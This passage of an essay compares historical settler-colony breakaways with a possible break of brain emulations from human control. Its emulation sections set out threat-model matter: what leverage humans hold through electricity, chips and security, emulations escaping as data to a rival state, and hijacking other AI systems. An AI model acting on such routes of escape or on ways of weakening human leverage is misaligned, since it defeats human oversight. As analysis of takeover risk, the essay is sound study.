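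The Swedish botanist Pehr Kalm, who visited in 1748, made the argument most fully. In *Colonial Independence*, an extract from his travels, he wrote that trade restrictions had made the colonists less fond of Britain, and that their many German, Dutch and French neighbours had no particular attachment to it. Englishmen had told him that the colonies could form an independent state within thirty to fifty years, and the Declaration of Independence came 28 years after his visit. When Kalm visited, though, the colonists needed Britain in wartime, because their coast was unguarded and the French harassed them by land. He concluded that the British government had reason to regard the French as "the best means of keeping the colonies in their due submission".

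In 1760, when Britain had to choose which conquests to keep, Franklin argued for Canada over the French sugar island of Guadeloupe. Wythepedia's *Interest of Great Britain Considered* credits his pamphlet with helping to persuade the government. Franklin dismissed the danger of independence because the colonies had failed to unite even against enemies who were burning their villages. He thought they would hardly unite against their own nation, which they loved "much more than they love one another" (extract in the National Humanities Center's *Observations on the disunity of the American colonies, 1722-1764*). He made an exception for "the most grievous Tyranny and Oppression".

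John Murrin criticised the French-threat argument in a 1973 essay. He found little solid evidence that a French Canada would have kept the colonists dependent on Britain after 1763 and made revolution less likely. Victory had produced much goodwill towards Britain, and the British army stayed popular in the colonies until the government sent it to Boston in 1768. In May 1763 a Massachusetts minister, Thomas Barnard, promised that the colonists would serve Britain with love and gratitude "till Time shall be no more".

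This is good evidence that France's defeat did not make the colonists want to leave the empire, but weaker evidence about what they would have dared to do once they quarrelled with Britain for other reasons. With a French army in Montreal, the delegates in Philadelphia in 1774 might have been more willing to accept a compromise like Galloway's. MacLeod claims only that the conquest of Canada made a revolution possible without making it inevitable.

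The war also changed too many things at once for the timing alone to show whether removing the French mattered. It left Britain with the debt and the American garrison that led Parliament to impose new taxes. Britain also had to govern French-speaking Catholics in Canada and manage new alliances with Indigenous nations. If France had kept Canada, Britain would still have owed most of the money and had an even stronger reason to station troops in America, so Parliament might well have taxed the colonists anyway. Franklin later said that if the colonies had accepted the union he proposed at Albany in 1754, they could have defended themselves, and Britain would have had no need to send troops and no pretext for the taxes.

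The defeat of France also made the British bolder, as in the model by de Figueiredo and colleagues, so a quarrel after 1763 was less risky for both sides. Irish Protestants, whom Breen compares with the colonists, still needed English help after English people had insulted them, and they stayed in the empire. So did the sugar islands, whose planters wanted British troops nearby. These cases support the French-threat argument better than the predictions do, because in them resentful or indebted people stayed when they needed protection.

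### How France helped the break succeed

Lewis Evans, who mapped the middle colonies, had reached the opposite conclusion to Kalm. He wrote in 1755 that an attempt at independence would be "truly dangerous" only if there were a strong enemy colony on the border, and he urged Britain to suppress French power in America. He presumably meant that the rebels could get help from such a colony.

The help came from France itself, which began secretly supplying the rebels in 1776 and signed an alliance with them in February 1778, after they had captured a British army at Saratoga. MacLeod credits the Americans' success partly to French subsidies, weapons, soldiers and warships, and argues that losing Canada had given France a strong motive for revenge. In 1781 a French fleet kept the Royal Navy from rescuing a British army at Yorktown in Virginia. That army surrendered to American and French troops,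 and Britain soon gave up trying to reconquer the colonies.

France had frightened the colonists into relying on Britain, yet less than twenty years later it helped them break away. Losing Canada had made France a safer ally, because it no longer had forts and settlers along the colonists' frontier, and in the treaty of 1778 it promised not to take Canada back. Nobody can say whether the Americans would have won without France, but they would certainly have had much more trouble trapping an army that the Royal Navy could supply and evacuate.

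### How soon could emulations outnumber humans?

In the fast case, the growth of emulations would make Franklin's colonists look slow. Suppose there are one million emulations and the number doubles every month, as fast as Hanson's economy. After *m* months the number is

*1,000,000 × 2^m*.

After 12 months there are about 4.1 billion emulations, and after 13 there are about 8.2 billion, roughly as many as there are humans today. These numbers understate how much work emulations can do. At 1,000 times human speed, the first million would already do as much thinking as a billion people, and three months later the emulations would do as much as eight billion.

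The emulations might not notice a population explosion. A calendar month would last them about 83 subjective years, so in subjective time their numbers would double less than a third as often as the colonists' did. A human government that spent a year drafting a policy for a small minority could find that the minority had become half the world. Even a slow-growing population can confuse politicians. Oeppen notes that Britain held its first census in 1801 partly because politicians could not agree whether the population was rising or falling.

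A slower doubling time would postpone the crossing without preventing it.

| Doubling time | Time from one million to over eight billion |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 13 months |
| 3 months | 3 years and 3 months |
| 1 year | 13 years |
| 25 years, as in Franklin's forecast | 325 years |

In the slow case, all the AI hardware estimated to exist at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations, or one for every four million of the world's 8.2 billion people. This number depends mainly on how much hardware one emulation needs. At 20,000 H100 chips each, a million emulations would need 500 times the AI chips estimated for that date.

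Electricity would be an even harder limit. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so one emulation would use about 14 megawatts before cooling. All the electricity the world generates could run only about 250,000 of them. Eight billion would need about two-thirds as much power as the Earth receives from the sun. Franklin wrote that living things multiply until they crowd "each others Means of Subsistence", and emulations that use this much power would reach that limit very early.

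If engineers could cut the hardware needed for each emulation by a factor of a thousand, the chips of 2026 could run two million, which would completely change the answer. The 2026 estimate considers training smaller neural networks to imitate an emulation, but could not establish how much hardware this would save, and describes it as doubtful that the copy would still develop over months or years as the original person would. The emulations that need the least hardware might therefore be the ones whose loyalty is hardest to predict.

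In the slow case, other AI systems would matter more to the balance of power than emulations. The hardware for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. A few thousand emulations would be weak opponents for human governments, unless the emulations could persuade or hijack many of those AI systems.

### What would emulations need from humans?

The colonists of 1763 mainly needed protection, but emulations would start out needing almost everything, from power and cooling to buildings for their computers. They would also need guards for the buildings, and laws to stop the owners from deleting or copying emulations at will.

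| Need | If humans withheld it | What could replace humans |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and cooling | Emulations would stop almost at once, though their saved states could survive | Power plants that robots run and repair |
| New chips | Growth would stop, and old chips would fail over several years | Automated mines and chip factories |
| Physical security | Anyone could seize or smash the hardware | Robot guards, or hardware spread across many sites |
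| Legal protection | Owners could delete, sell or copy them | Their own courts, or another country's |

Control of electricity gives humans the fastest-acting leverage over emulations. Control of chip factories might last longest, because making advanced chips requires rare machines and a long chain of specialised suppliers. If humans imposed a chip embargo and existing chips lasted five years, emulations running 1,000 times faster than humans would have 5,000 subjective years to design replacements. But they would still be limited by how fast a factory can physically be built.

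This dependence might last. In an Econlib review, Bryan Caplan argues against Hanson's forecast of monthly doubling, saying that growth would run into hundreds of bottlenecks, including building permits and scarce resources, and that humans would have to do any crucial task that emulations did badly. The same bottlenecks would give humans bargaining power. If robots did 99 per cent of the work of keeping a data centre running, the people who did the rest could still shut it down by going on strike.

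Capable AI will probably come before emulations, however, so robots may already be running power stations and factories when the first emulation wakes up. Emulations would then depend on whoever controlled the robots, perhaps a government or a few companies, and most humans would have no labour to withhold. Taking control of the robots would affect emulations roughly as the conquest of Canada affected the colonists, by making it much less dangerous to leave without giving them a new reason to do so.

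### Could a rival state support a break?

A government that wanted to weaken its rival might offer that rival's emulations electricity, hardware and legal rights. It would not need a navy, because an emulation could escape as data if it got access to a fast enough connection. In the slow case, each emulation would cost $350 million a year to run, but a large state could still afford several and might want them for what they knew about the country they had left. In the fast case, emulations could be so cheap to run that a small country could take in millions.

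A foreign rival would find it much harder to help emulations that stayed where they were. French ships could sail to Virginia, but a foreign army could not protect a data centre in the middle of another country without starting a war, and the owners could cut the power before the army arrived. A rival would therefore be more useful to emulations that wanted to emigrate than to those that wanted to take over the place where they lived. Humans could discourage some emulations from leaving by treating them well enough that a foreign offer was not tempting.

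The emulations would also have to trust their new host. A state that received an emulation's data could copy it and force the copies to work, which France could not do to the American colonists. The state could promise citizenship to one copy and secretly enslave a thousand others. Emulations that feared this might stay attached to a homeland whose courts protected them, much as Logan and Kalm thought fear of the French kept the colonists attached to Britain.

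The host would also be taking a risk. France spent more than a billion livres on the American war, and the debt helped bring down its monarchy within a decade. A state that supported a breakaway society of emulations might soon have to govern a fast-growing population of people who had already left one homeland.

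## Why did other settler colonies stay, or leave in peace?

France's help better explains how the thirteen colonies won their war than why they started it. One revolution is not enough to tell which of its circumstances caused it, because they were all present at once. Other settler colonies shared only some of those circumstances. In 1776 the thirteen were only about half of Britain's colonies in the Americas, and the rest stayed in the empire.

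### The sugar islands

Jamaica, Barbados and the smaller British islands in the Caribbean had elected assemblies that fought their governors for power, much as Virginia's did. Barbadians had complained of taxation without representation as early as 1651, and the Stamp Act taxed them too. Crowds rioted against it in St Kitts and Nevis, but Jamaica and Barbados complied. No island assembly passed a resolution against the Townshend duties, according to James Robertson's review of *An Empire Divided* in the *William and Mary Quarterly*.

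Andrew O'Shaughnessy argues in *An Empire Divided* (2000) that white colonists in the British Caribbean had much stronger ties to Britain than the mainland colonists did. One tie was the sugar trade. French planters grew sugar more cheaply (The Spectator 2000), so British planters needed a home market that kept French sugar out. Jamaican planters received more for their sugar under British trade laws, which reduced what Virginians received for tobacco.

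White islanders were also afraid of the people they enslaved. About 50,000 whites lived on the islands among some 416,000 black and free coloured people, or about one for every eight. On the mainland, whites outnumbered black people by more than four to one. Mainland colonists objected to housing British troops, but the island assemblies helped pay for theirs and built them new barracks.

Many sugar planters hoped to get rich and return to Britain. More than a third of Jamaica's planters were living there by 1740, and two-thirds by 1800. Those still on the island sent about 300 children a year to British schools, and a third of the children never returned. Some absentees entered the House of Commons, where Jamaica's agent counted 48 members with West Indian connections in 1781. Lord North, the prime minister during the American Revolution, used to say that the sugar planters were the only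 masters he ever had. They thus had something close to the representation that Britain never offered the mainland colonies.

Any of these ties might have been enough, so it is hard to tell how much each one mattered. O'Shaughnessy thinks that fear of British force and the impracticality of a revolt are not enough to explain the islands' loyalty. Another review of *An Empire Divided* contrasts his view with Jack Greene's, which stresses how similar the islands were to the mainland. Comparing the islands with one another gives O'Shaughnessy's view only limited support. Barbados had the highest proportion of whites, relatively few absentees and little fear of a slave revolt, so on his view it should have resisted the stamp tax most. Instead it complied, while St Kitts rioted, even though absentees had owned half the property there in 1745. But very few islanders could vote, so the assemblies'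 records show little of what poorer whites wanted.

The Caribbean islands are clearer evidence against selection as the cause of the American break. O'Shaughnessy finds little difference in background or motive between the early emigrants to the islands and those to Virginia and Maryland, yet their descendants took opposite sides in 1776.

The planters stayed in the empire even when Britain turned against slavery. In *Simon Taylor to Chaloner Arcedeckne, 5 December 1792*, a Jamaican planter who feared the end of the slave trade warned that "when hatred once begins, separation is not a great way behind". Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and slavery itself in the 1830s, paying the owners £20 million in compensation. In 1846 it began removing protection for British sugar, and one absentee planter tried to alarm London by predicting that the islands would join the United States. The planters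 complained bitterly but never rebelled. They still needed British troops and had no army of their own.

### Nova Scotia's neutral Yankees

Nova Scotia did not follow Massachusetts into rebellion, although three-quarters of its roughly 20,000 inhabitants in 1775 were New Englanders. Culture and descent alone therefore did not decide who rebelled. Many of the New Englanders had moved there after the Seven Years' War to farm land from which Britain had expelled the French-speaking Acadians. Most sympathised with the rebels but tried to stay neutral. People in Yarmouth described themselves as "divided betwixt natural affection to our nearest relations" and loyalty to the king.

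Rawlyk's *The American Revolution and Nova Scotia Reconsidered* compares three explanations for why Nova Scotia did not join the American Revolution. Rawlyk prefers J. B. Brebner's view that the settlements were too scattered to gather an army and the rebels had no navy to bring them one. Some historians instead credit the merchants of Halifax, who traded with Britain and hoped to take over New England's business in the Caribbean, but Halifax had only 1,800 people and settlers elsewhere disliked the merchants. W. B. Kerr thought Nova Scotians lacked national feeling, which Rawlyk says underrates their sympathy for the rebels.

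Events on the Chignecto isthmus, which joins Nova Scotia to the mainland, support Brebner. In late 1775 the colony's assembly voted to call out a fifth of the militia and to tax settlers to pay for it. Almost 250 people on the isthmus signed a protest, and the governor, Francis Legge, quickly suspended both laws. A few weeks later, two local leaders, Jonathan Eddy and John Allan, asked their neighbours about a rising. Most said they would welcome an American army but would not rebel without one.

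George Washington refused to send an expedition to Nova Scotia. He had already turned down a similar plan in 1775, because it would be a war of conquest and British warships would probably catch the expedition. Jonathan Eddy went ahead anyway in November 1776 with about 180 men. They attacked Fort Cumberland, which had fewer than 200 defenders, and fled when reinforcements arrived by sea. More than half of the New Englanders on the isthmus supported neither side. American privateers then raided the coast until 1782, and their victims began to favour Britain.

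Nova Scotia stayed, but many of its people did so in 1776 because they saw no safe way to leave. Humans could make a serious mistake by taking similar caution among emulations for loyalty. Legge's retreat may also have mattered. Parliament also retreated under pressure when it repealed the Stamp Act, but it also passed the Declaratory Act and later tried other taxes.

### Spanish America and the missing king

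Spain ruled its American colonies for almost three centuries before they broke away. The creoles there, people of Spanish descent born in America, had larger grievances than the British colonists. In the later eighteenth century, Charles III of Spain imposed new taxes, collected them more efficiently and tightened Spain's control of trade. In the "Creole Pioneers" chapter of *Imagined Communities*, the political scientist Benedict Anderson writes that the crown's annual revenue from Mexico rose from about 3 million pesos early in the century to 14 million by its end. Of that 14 million, only 4 million paid for governing Mexico, another 4 million subsidised other colonies, and 6 million was profit.

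Mexico had about six million people, so each paid roughly 2.3 pesos on average. A peso was the same coin as the Spanish dollar, so this was about ten times what people in Massachusetts had paid in tax in 1765.

Spain also kept its highest colonial offices for men from Spain. Of the 170 viceroys before 1813, only four were creoles, although fewer than one in twenty of the 3.2 million whites in Spanish America came from Spain.

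These grievances led to protests and some large revolts, but no colony left. In 1781 thousands of people marched towards Bogotá, in what is now Colombia, to protest against taxes, but they still professed loyalty to the king. The break began only after Napoleon invaded Spain. In 1808 he forced Charles IV and his son Ferdinand to give up the crown and made his brother king.

*Identity, Enlightenment and Political Dissent in Late Colonial Spanish America* (McFarlane 1998) describes an old idea among Creole elites that the monarchy was a group of separate kingdoms that shared one king but kept their own laws and nobility. Mexico or Peru therefore owed obedience to the king but not to the people of Spain. This helps to explain why, with Ferdinand in a French prison, leading townspeople in Caracas, Buenos Aires and other cities set up juntas, or governing committees, which claimed to rule in his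 name. French armies held much of Spain, so Spain could do little to stop the juntas. The American colonists had reached a similar theory by 1774, but their king was free and opposed them.

Spain then tried giving its colonies representation, which Britain had refused to do. In 1809 the government resisting Napoleon declared the American territories equal parts of the monarchy and offered them nine seats on its central junta. Spain had 36, although more people lived in the Americas. The constitution of 1812 gave Americans many more seats in parliament, but it left most people of African descent out of the count, which reduced America's share. Creoles could see from the allocation of seats that Spain was not treating them as the equals it had declared them to be. Ferdinand returned in 1814, abolished the constitution and sent an army to the Americas. By 1826 Spain had lost the whole American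 mainland.

### Did a new identity cause the Spanish break?

Anderson asks why Spain's empire split into eighteen states whose citizens were willing to die for them. Part of his answer is that creole officials could usually rise only within their own colony, while an official from Spain could serve in Mexico, then in Peru, and finish in Madrid. In each colony, creoles whose careers had stopped for this reason met one another, and Anderson argues that over time they came to see the colony as their country. Local newspapers gave readers a similar sense of belonging together. The new states largely kept the boundaries of Spain's administrative units.

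McFarlane accepts that careers mattered but thinks Anderson exaggerates their effect. Few creoles held high office. Most took part in politics only in their own towns, because Spanish America had no regional assemblies like Virginia's. Creole pride was also much older than the wish for independence. Creole writers had long celebrated their own countries while remaining loyal to the king, and creoles caused no trouble when a disputed succession brought the Bourbons to the throne after 1700.

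*Nacionalismo criollo desacreditado* ("Creole nationalism discredited", 2023) describes the troubled reception of Anderson's theory among specialists on independence, many of whom now treat the revolutions as part of a crisis of the whole monarchy that began in Spain. According to the encyclopedia entry *Creole Nationalism*, most scholars who look for nationalism in Latin American novels find a mature form only in the last decades of the nineteenth century. Anderson's theory therefore seems better at explaining where the empire split than why it split. As in the thirteen colonies, much of the national identity developed after independence.

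Creoles' fear of the people they ruled could push them toward independence or toward loyalty to Spain. Anderson writes that in Venezuela, Mexico and Peru, fear of slave or Indian uprisings was an early motive for independence, and that it grew after 1808 because Spain could no longer send soldiers. Simón Bolívar, who led much of the fighting against Spain, thought a slave revolt "a thousand times worse than a Spanish invasion". Yet many Peruvian creoles, who remembered a great Indian uprising in 1780, supported Spain until armies from other parts of South America arrived. Cuba's planters relied on Spanish troops, and the island remained Spanish until 1898. Whether fear of revolt kept elites loyal or weakened their loyalty seems to have depended on whether the homeland could protect them.

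### Brazil keeps the crown

Portugal's rulers escaped Napoleon by moving to Brazil, their largest colony. In November 1807 the prince regent, later King João VI, sailed with thousands of courtiers and officials under British naval escort. Rio de Janeiro became the capital of the empire. João opened Brazil's ports to foreign trade, and in 1815 he made Brazil a kingdom equal in rank to Portugal.

A revolution in Portugal forced João to return in 1821. The new parliament in Lisbon began to take apart the government in Rio and ordered João's son Pedro home. Brazil had deputies in Lisbon, but the Portuguese outvoted them. Pedro stayed and declared independence in September 1822. Portuguese troops held out in Bahia and parts of the north for about another year, but the fighting killed far fewer people than the wars in Spanish America. Portugal recognised Brazil in 1825 in return for £2 million.

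Anderson cites two reasons why Brazil developed differently from its neighbours. Spanish America had 23 universities, while Portugal allowed none in its colonies, so the sons of the Brazilian elite studied together at Coimbra in Portugal. Portugal was also more willing than Spain to give American-born men high office. Brazil's landowners also had reason to avoid a long war, since a large part of the population was enslaved and might have used the war to revolt.

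Under Pedro, Brazilians could separate from Portugal and keep its royal family. He already had ministers and a treasury, so they didn't have to create a government during a war. But the court's stay had also given Brazil a higher status, which its leaders didn't want to lose. Rio was a colonial city until 1808, and most people there would probably have accepted orders from Lisbon then, but its leaders were unwilling to do so after thirteen years as a capital. Massachusetts had reacted in much the same way when Parliament took away its elected council.

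### Settlers who rebelled to keep ruling others

Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, had governed its internal affairs since 1923. In 1965 about 220,000 whites controlled a country with roughly four million Africans, very few of whom could vote for most seats in parliament. Britain had recently given independence to nearby Zambia and Malawi under African governments. It would not give Rhodesia independence unless the settlers accepted steady progress towards majority rule.

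Rhodesia's prime minister, Ian Smith, declared independence on 11 November 1965 in a document that imitated the American Declaration of 1776 but ended with "God Save the Queen". Many white Rhodesians had emigrated from Britain since 1945, and Smith had flown for the Royal Air Force in the Second World War. The settlers had a telephone line to London and paid no British taxes. They broke away because Britain would no longer guarantee their rule over the Black majority.

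Britain responded with economic sanctions. Its prime minister, Harold Wilson, had already publicly ruled out an invasion, so the settlers knew they were unlikely to face British troops. They also had their own army and air force, and help from South Africa and the Portuguese in Mozambique. Their government lasted until African guerrillas and growing isolation forced it to negotiate, and Zimbabwe became independent under majority rule in 1980.

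The settlers of French Algeria were even closer to their homeland. They could sail to Marseille in about a day, and they elected members to the French parliament because France treated Algeria as part of France. About a million of them lived among some nine million Muslims, most of whom had far less political power. In 1954 Algerian nationalists began a war for independence. In May 1958 settlers and army officers in Algiers, who feared that Paris would negotiate, seized the government buildings and helped bring Charles de Gaulle to power.

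De Gaulle then offered Algerians a vote on their future, and three-quarters of voters approved the policy in a referendum in January 1961. That April, four retired generals took control of Algiers with the support of many settlers. The revolt collapsed within five days because most of the army, including conscripts who heard de Gaulle's appeal on their radios, would not follow the generals. Some settlers joined a terrorist campaign, but Algeria became independent in July 1962 and most settlers moved to France. They had rejected their government's authority in order to keep Algeria French.

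Algeria weakens the idea that seats in parliament would have kept the thirteen colonies loyal. Its settlers had seats, but they rebelled when the majority in France voted against what they cared about most. Rhodesia and Algeria also suggest that emulations could break with humans for a reason that has little to do with taxes. A small group of emulations that controlled a large workforce of copies or other AI systems might fight to keep its power if humans decided to give those workers rights.

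### Equals or followers?

Greek colonies usually governed themselves from the start. A founding city expected honours from its colony, such as precedence at sacrifices, but could rarely give it orders. Thucydides's *History of the Peloponnesian War* describes how Corcyra, now Corfu, stopped honouring its founding city, Corinth. Corcyra had grown as rich as almost any Greek city and owned 120 warships.

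The two cities went to war over Epidamnus, a colony that Corcyra had founded under a Corinthian leader. The people of Epidamnus had driven out their nobles, who then attacked the town with foreign allies. Corcyra refused to help the townspeople, so they turned to Corinth, which sent troops and new settlers. Corcyra besieged the town and offered arbitration. Corinth would not negotiate during the siege and sent 75 ships, which Corcyra defeated. Corinth then spent about two years building a bigger fleet. In 433 BC both cities sent envoys to Athens, Corcyra to ask for an alliance and Corinth to prevent one.

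In Thucydides, the Corcyraeans argue that any colony honours its parent city when treated well and turns away from it when treated unjustly. They say colonists go out as the equals of those who stay behind, not as their slaves. Corinth's envoys answer that Corinth founded Corcyra to lead it and to receive proper respect. They say their other colonies love them, so Corcyra's hostility must be its own fault.

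Corinth had some evidence for this, since its colonies Leucas and Ambracia had lent it eighteen ships. But smaller cities may simply have needed Corinth more. Thucydides also partly composed the speeches. He says he made speakers say what he thought each occasion required, while keeping to the general sense of their words. And both Corinth and Corcyra were trying to win the support of the Athenian navy. Athens sided with Corcyra, and the quarrel helped start the Peloponnesian War.

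Corinth was only a few days' sail from its colony Corcyra and did not tax it, yet the two cities fought over rank and over a third city that both claimed. Emulations might likewise fully control their own affairs and still quarrel with humans over who deserved respect or who should protect a group of newer emulations.

In another ancient story, the bond between a homeland and its colony survived even though the homeland did not rule the colony. The Phoenicians of Tyre, in modern Lebanon, had founded Carthage in North Africa. Herodotus reports in his *Histories* that the Persian king Cambyses, who conquered Egypt in about 525 BC, ordered his fleet to attack Carthage. The Phoenician crews refused, saying that strong oaths bound them and that it would be impious to attack their own offspring. Cambyses gave up the plan because the Phoenicians had joined him voluntarily and the fleet was too weak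 without them.

Herodotus wrote several generations later, and Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Herodotus* suggests that he shaped the episode with a later Persian campaign in mind, in which Greeks served in the fleet that attacked Greece. The story also concerns a homeland sparing its colony, whereas the worry about emulations is that they might harm the people they came from. Other ancient writers say that Carthage sent offerings to Tyre's chief temple for centuries and sheltered some of Tyre's women and children when Alexander the Great besieged the city in 332 BC. But Carthage sent no army to save Tyre. Kinship may have been strong enough to prevent an attack but not to bring Carthage into a dangerous war.

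### The cases side by side

Canada has two rows in the table because its government changed so much between the two periods. "Opposed interests" covers trade, debt, land and rule over other peoples.

| Case | Distance | Opposed interests | Self-government | Tax or status grievance | Need for protection | Trigger | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirteen colonies, 1775 | 4–7 weeks | Some | Strong | Strong | Low after 1763 | Coercive Acts | Break after a long war |
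| British Caribbean, 1775 | About 5 weeks | Few | Strong | Mild | Very high | None | Stayed |
| Nova Scotia, 1775 | Weeks | Some | Weak | Mild | Low, but British navy in control | Militia tax, soon suspended | Stayed, mostly neutral |
| Canada, 1837 | Weeks | Some | Partial | Strong | Medium | London overrode an assembly | Failed rebellions |
| Canada after 1848 | Weeks, later minutes | Few | Strong and growing | Mild | Medium | None | Left by agreement |
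| Australia after 1855 | Months, later hours | Few | Strong and growing | Mild | High | None | Left by agreement |
| Spanish America, 1808 | Months | Strong | Mainly in towns | Strong | High in places, but Spain could not meet it | Napoleon took the crown | Break after long wars |
| Brazil, 1822 | About 2 months | Strong | Strong since 1808 | Strong | Low | Lisbon cut Rio's powers | Break after a short war |
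| Rhodesia, 1965 | Hours by air | Strong | Strong | Strong | High, but Britain would not meet it | Britain insisted on progress to majority rule | Break without a British invasion |
| French Algeria, 1961 | About a day | Strong | Limited, with seats in Paris | Strong | Very high | Paris accepted self-determination | Failed revolt |
| Corcyra, 435 BC | Days | Strong | Complete | Strong | Low at first | Dispute over Epidamnus | War |
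| Carthage, about 525 BC | Weeks | Few | Complete | None recorded | Low | Persian order to attack it | Peace |

### Which conditions separated the breaks from the rest?

Distance is a poor predictor of which colonies broke from their homelands. Australia was far from Britain but stayed until it could leave by agreement, while the settlers of Algeria rebelled only a day's sail from France. Self-government is little better as a predictor, since the sugar islands had it and stayed. Every colony that broke away or fought its homeland had a serious grievance, but so did the people who resented Spain's taxes and appointments in 1780, and their colonies stayed for another generation. Colonies that broke away often had interests strongly opposed to their homeland's, but the thirteen colonies did not.

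Three conditions together fit the table better than any one column:

1. The homeland was taking away, or seemed likely to take away, a power or status that the settlers already regarded as theirs.
2. The settlers no longer expected enough protection from the homeland to make obedience worthwhile. Some did not need it, and others thought the homeland could not or would not give it.
3. The settlers had institutions of their own that could raise money and soldiers, or could quickly build them.

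The thirteen colonies, Brazil, Rhodesia and Corcyra met all three conditions, as did much of Spanish America once its town councils had created juntas. The sugar islands failed the second in 1775 and the third later, when Britain turned against slavery. Nova Scotia failed the third because its people could not raise a force that would survive the Royal Navy's arrival. The settlers of Algeria met the first two but failed the third because they depended on an army that mostly obeyed the French government. Canada after 1848 and Australia did not meet the first, because the British government was giving them more powers.

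Colonies that had a grievance but too little power to break away saw protests or failed revolts, while powerful colonies with no such grievance became independent by agreement. This would explain why Spain's taxes and appointments angered its colonists so much for so long before they broke away. It would also explain why a smaller dispute could be more dangerous in Massachusetts, where the assembly controlled its own treasury and the towns had their own militia.

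The homeland's response then strongly affected how violent the break became. Britain in 1775 and Spain in 1815 sent armies across the Atlantic to recover their colonies. Portugal had few troops to send, and Britain chose not to fight the Rhodesian settlers. A colony could leave without harming its homeland unless either side tried to force the outcome.

### How far can the table be trusted?

The three conditions come from the same cases they explain, so the good fit does not confirm them. A fair test would need cases that played no part in choosing the conditions. The table also has only twelve rows, two of them about Canada. Even if each of the first five columns had only two possible entries, there would be 32 possible combinations, and at least twenty would have no example.

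The cases also influenced one another. Venezuela's constitution of 1811 copied many passages from that of the United States, and Rhodesia's settlers imitated the American Declaration of Independence. Creoles across the Spanish Caribbean had watched the slave revolt in French Saint-Domingue. British ministers who dealt with Canada had the American war in mind. Imitation may therefore explain some of the similarities between the breaks, and some of the peaceful departures may have happened because governments had learned from earlier wars.

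Famous breaks are also much easier to find than colonies where little happened. Thucydides says far less about Leucas, which stayed friendly with Corinth, than about Corcyra, whose prominence in his history Bruzzone (2017) calls a puzzle. The Azores and Bermuda had no inhabitants before Europeans settled them, and they still belong to Portugal and Britain. A list of every settler colony would contain many more cases like these, and might show that the three conditions sometimes occurred without a break.

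The end date of a comparison can change its result. Short's review, *Imperial Crucible*, covers a later book by Trevor Burnard and O'Shaughnessy that uses Ireland and the West Indies to weigh the causes of the American Revolution. Short writes that fear for their trade kept the Irish from following the Americans. The historian Jeremy Black, who also reviewed the book, notes that Ireland did rebel in 1798. In a comparison that ended in 1790, Ireland would count as a colony that stayed.

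Many of the entries are judgements that another reader could reasonably change. The row for Spanish America combines Buenos Aires, which Spain never recovered after 1810, with Peru, which Spain held until the 1820s. The entry for the thirteen colonies' need for protection is "low after 1763", but settlers on the frontier still feared attacks by Native Americans and often wanted soldiers nearby. Knowing that the colonists later rebelled can also bias that entry towards "low". If it were "medium", as it is for Canada, the second condition would explain less of the difference between the two, and London's willingness to give up control would explain more.

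## Who was harmed when settlers broke away?

The frontier settlers who wanted soldiers nearby were moving onto land where other people already lived. After the colonies broke away, Britain recovered within a few years, but the Native American nations west of the mountains lost almost all their land. How badly a break by emulations would hurt biological humans depends largely on whether humans would be in Britain's position or that of the Native American nations.

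### What Britain lost

Britain spent roughly £80 million on the American War of Independence, and its national debt nearly doubled. Tens of thousands of its soldiers and sailors died, most of them from disease. It also gave Florida to Spain and Tobago to France in the peace settlement. Nearly all of these losses came from fighting to keep the colonies. Adam Smith had argued in *The Wealth of Nations* that Britain would do better to part from them as friends and sign a trade treaty, though he expected that no government would give up territory willingly.

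The rebels did little harm to Britain itself. American privateers captured many British merchant ships, and in April 1778 John Paul Jones, a Scot in the American navy, raided the English port of Whitehaven. He tried to burn the ships in the harbour but mostly failed. France and Spain planned an invasion of England in 1779, but the Americans never planned one. They wanted Parliament to stop governing them and had no wish to govern Britain or to live there.

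British merchants had feared losing their American customers, but most of the customers came back. Americans still liked British goods, and British firms still offered long credit. British exports to the United States in 1784 were already above their average for the last years before the war. They then fell, but by the late 1790s they were well above their highest colonial level.

The two countries fought again from 1812 to 1815. Congress declared war mainly because the Royal Navy was stopping American ships that traded with France and forcing some of their sailors to serve Britain. American armies invaded Canada and failed to hold it, British troops burned the White House and the Capitol, and the peace treaty restored the old borders. The two countries settled later disputes by negotiation or arbitration, grew close from the 1890s, and fought on the same side in both world wars.

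If humans were in Britain's position, the harm they suffered from a break would depend mostly on how hard they fought to prevent it. But humans in Hanson's scenario would live on payments from emulations, and Britain did not depend on America that way. Britain and America also took more than a century to reconcile. In the fast case, emulations would live through a century in about five weeks, but the humans would still be the same people who had lost the war, and presumably just as angry.

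### A line along the mountains

On 7 October 1763 George III issued a proclamation that limited where colonists could settle. Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada reproduces the text in *The Royal Proclamation of 1763*. Governors could no longer grant land beyond the sources of the rivers that flow into the Atlantic, which put the boundary along the Appalachian Mountains. Colonists already living west of it had to leave. Only the crown could buy land it had reserved for Native Americans, and it had to do so at a public meeting with the people who owned the land.

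Britain had its own reasons for protecting Native Americans. According to Mount Vernon's *Proclamation Line of 1763*, officials in London wanted to avoid another expensive war. Native American nations around the Great Lakes and in the Ohio Valley had attacked British forts and settlements in 1763, partly because settlers were moving onto their land. Officials also worried that farmers far from the coast would smuggle their crops to foreign markets and become hard to control.

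Many settlers crossed the line anyway. It was a greater obstacle to land speculators, who needed legal titles before they could sell. George Washington, himself a speculator, told his agent in 1767 that the proclamation was only "a temporary expedient to quiet the minds of the Indians", in a letter that the history writer Greenspan quotes, and urged him to buy land illegally. The king had indeed reserved the land only "for the present", and treaties in 1768 and 1770 moved the boundary west. In one of these treaties, the Iroquois sold land that the Shawnee and others used for hunting.

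Most historians doubt that the boundary directly caused the Revolution, but it gave rich Virginians another reason to resent London. The Declaration of Independence includes a complaint that the king had made new land harder to obtain. In 1783 Britain gave the United States the land as far west as the Mississippi. The peace treaty did not mention the Native American nations living there, although several had fought on Britain's side.

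### What happened west of the line

Kentucky, Tennessee and Ohio had about 110,000 settlers and enslaved people in 1790, and nearly 1.6 million in 1820. Congress had promised in 1787 never to take Native American land without consent, except in lawful wars. But American armies fought the nations of the Ohio country until 1794, and the treaty that followed gave the United States most of Ohio.

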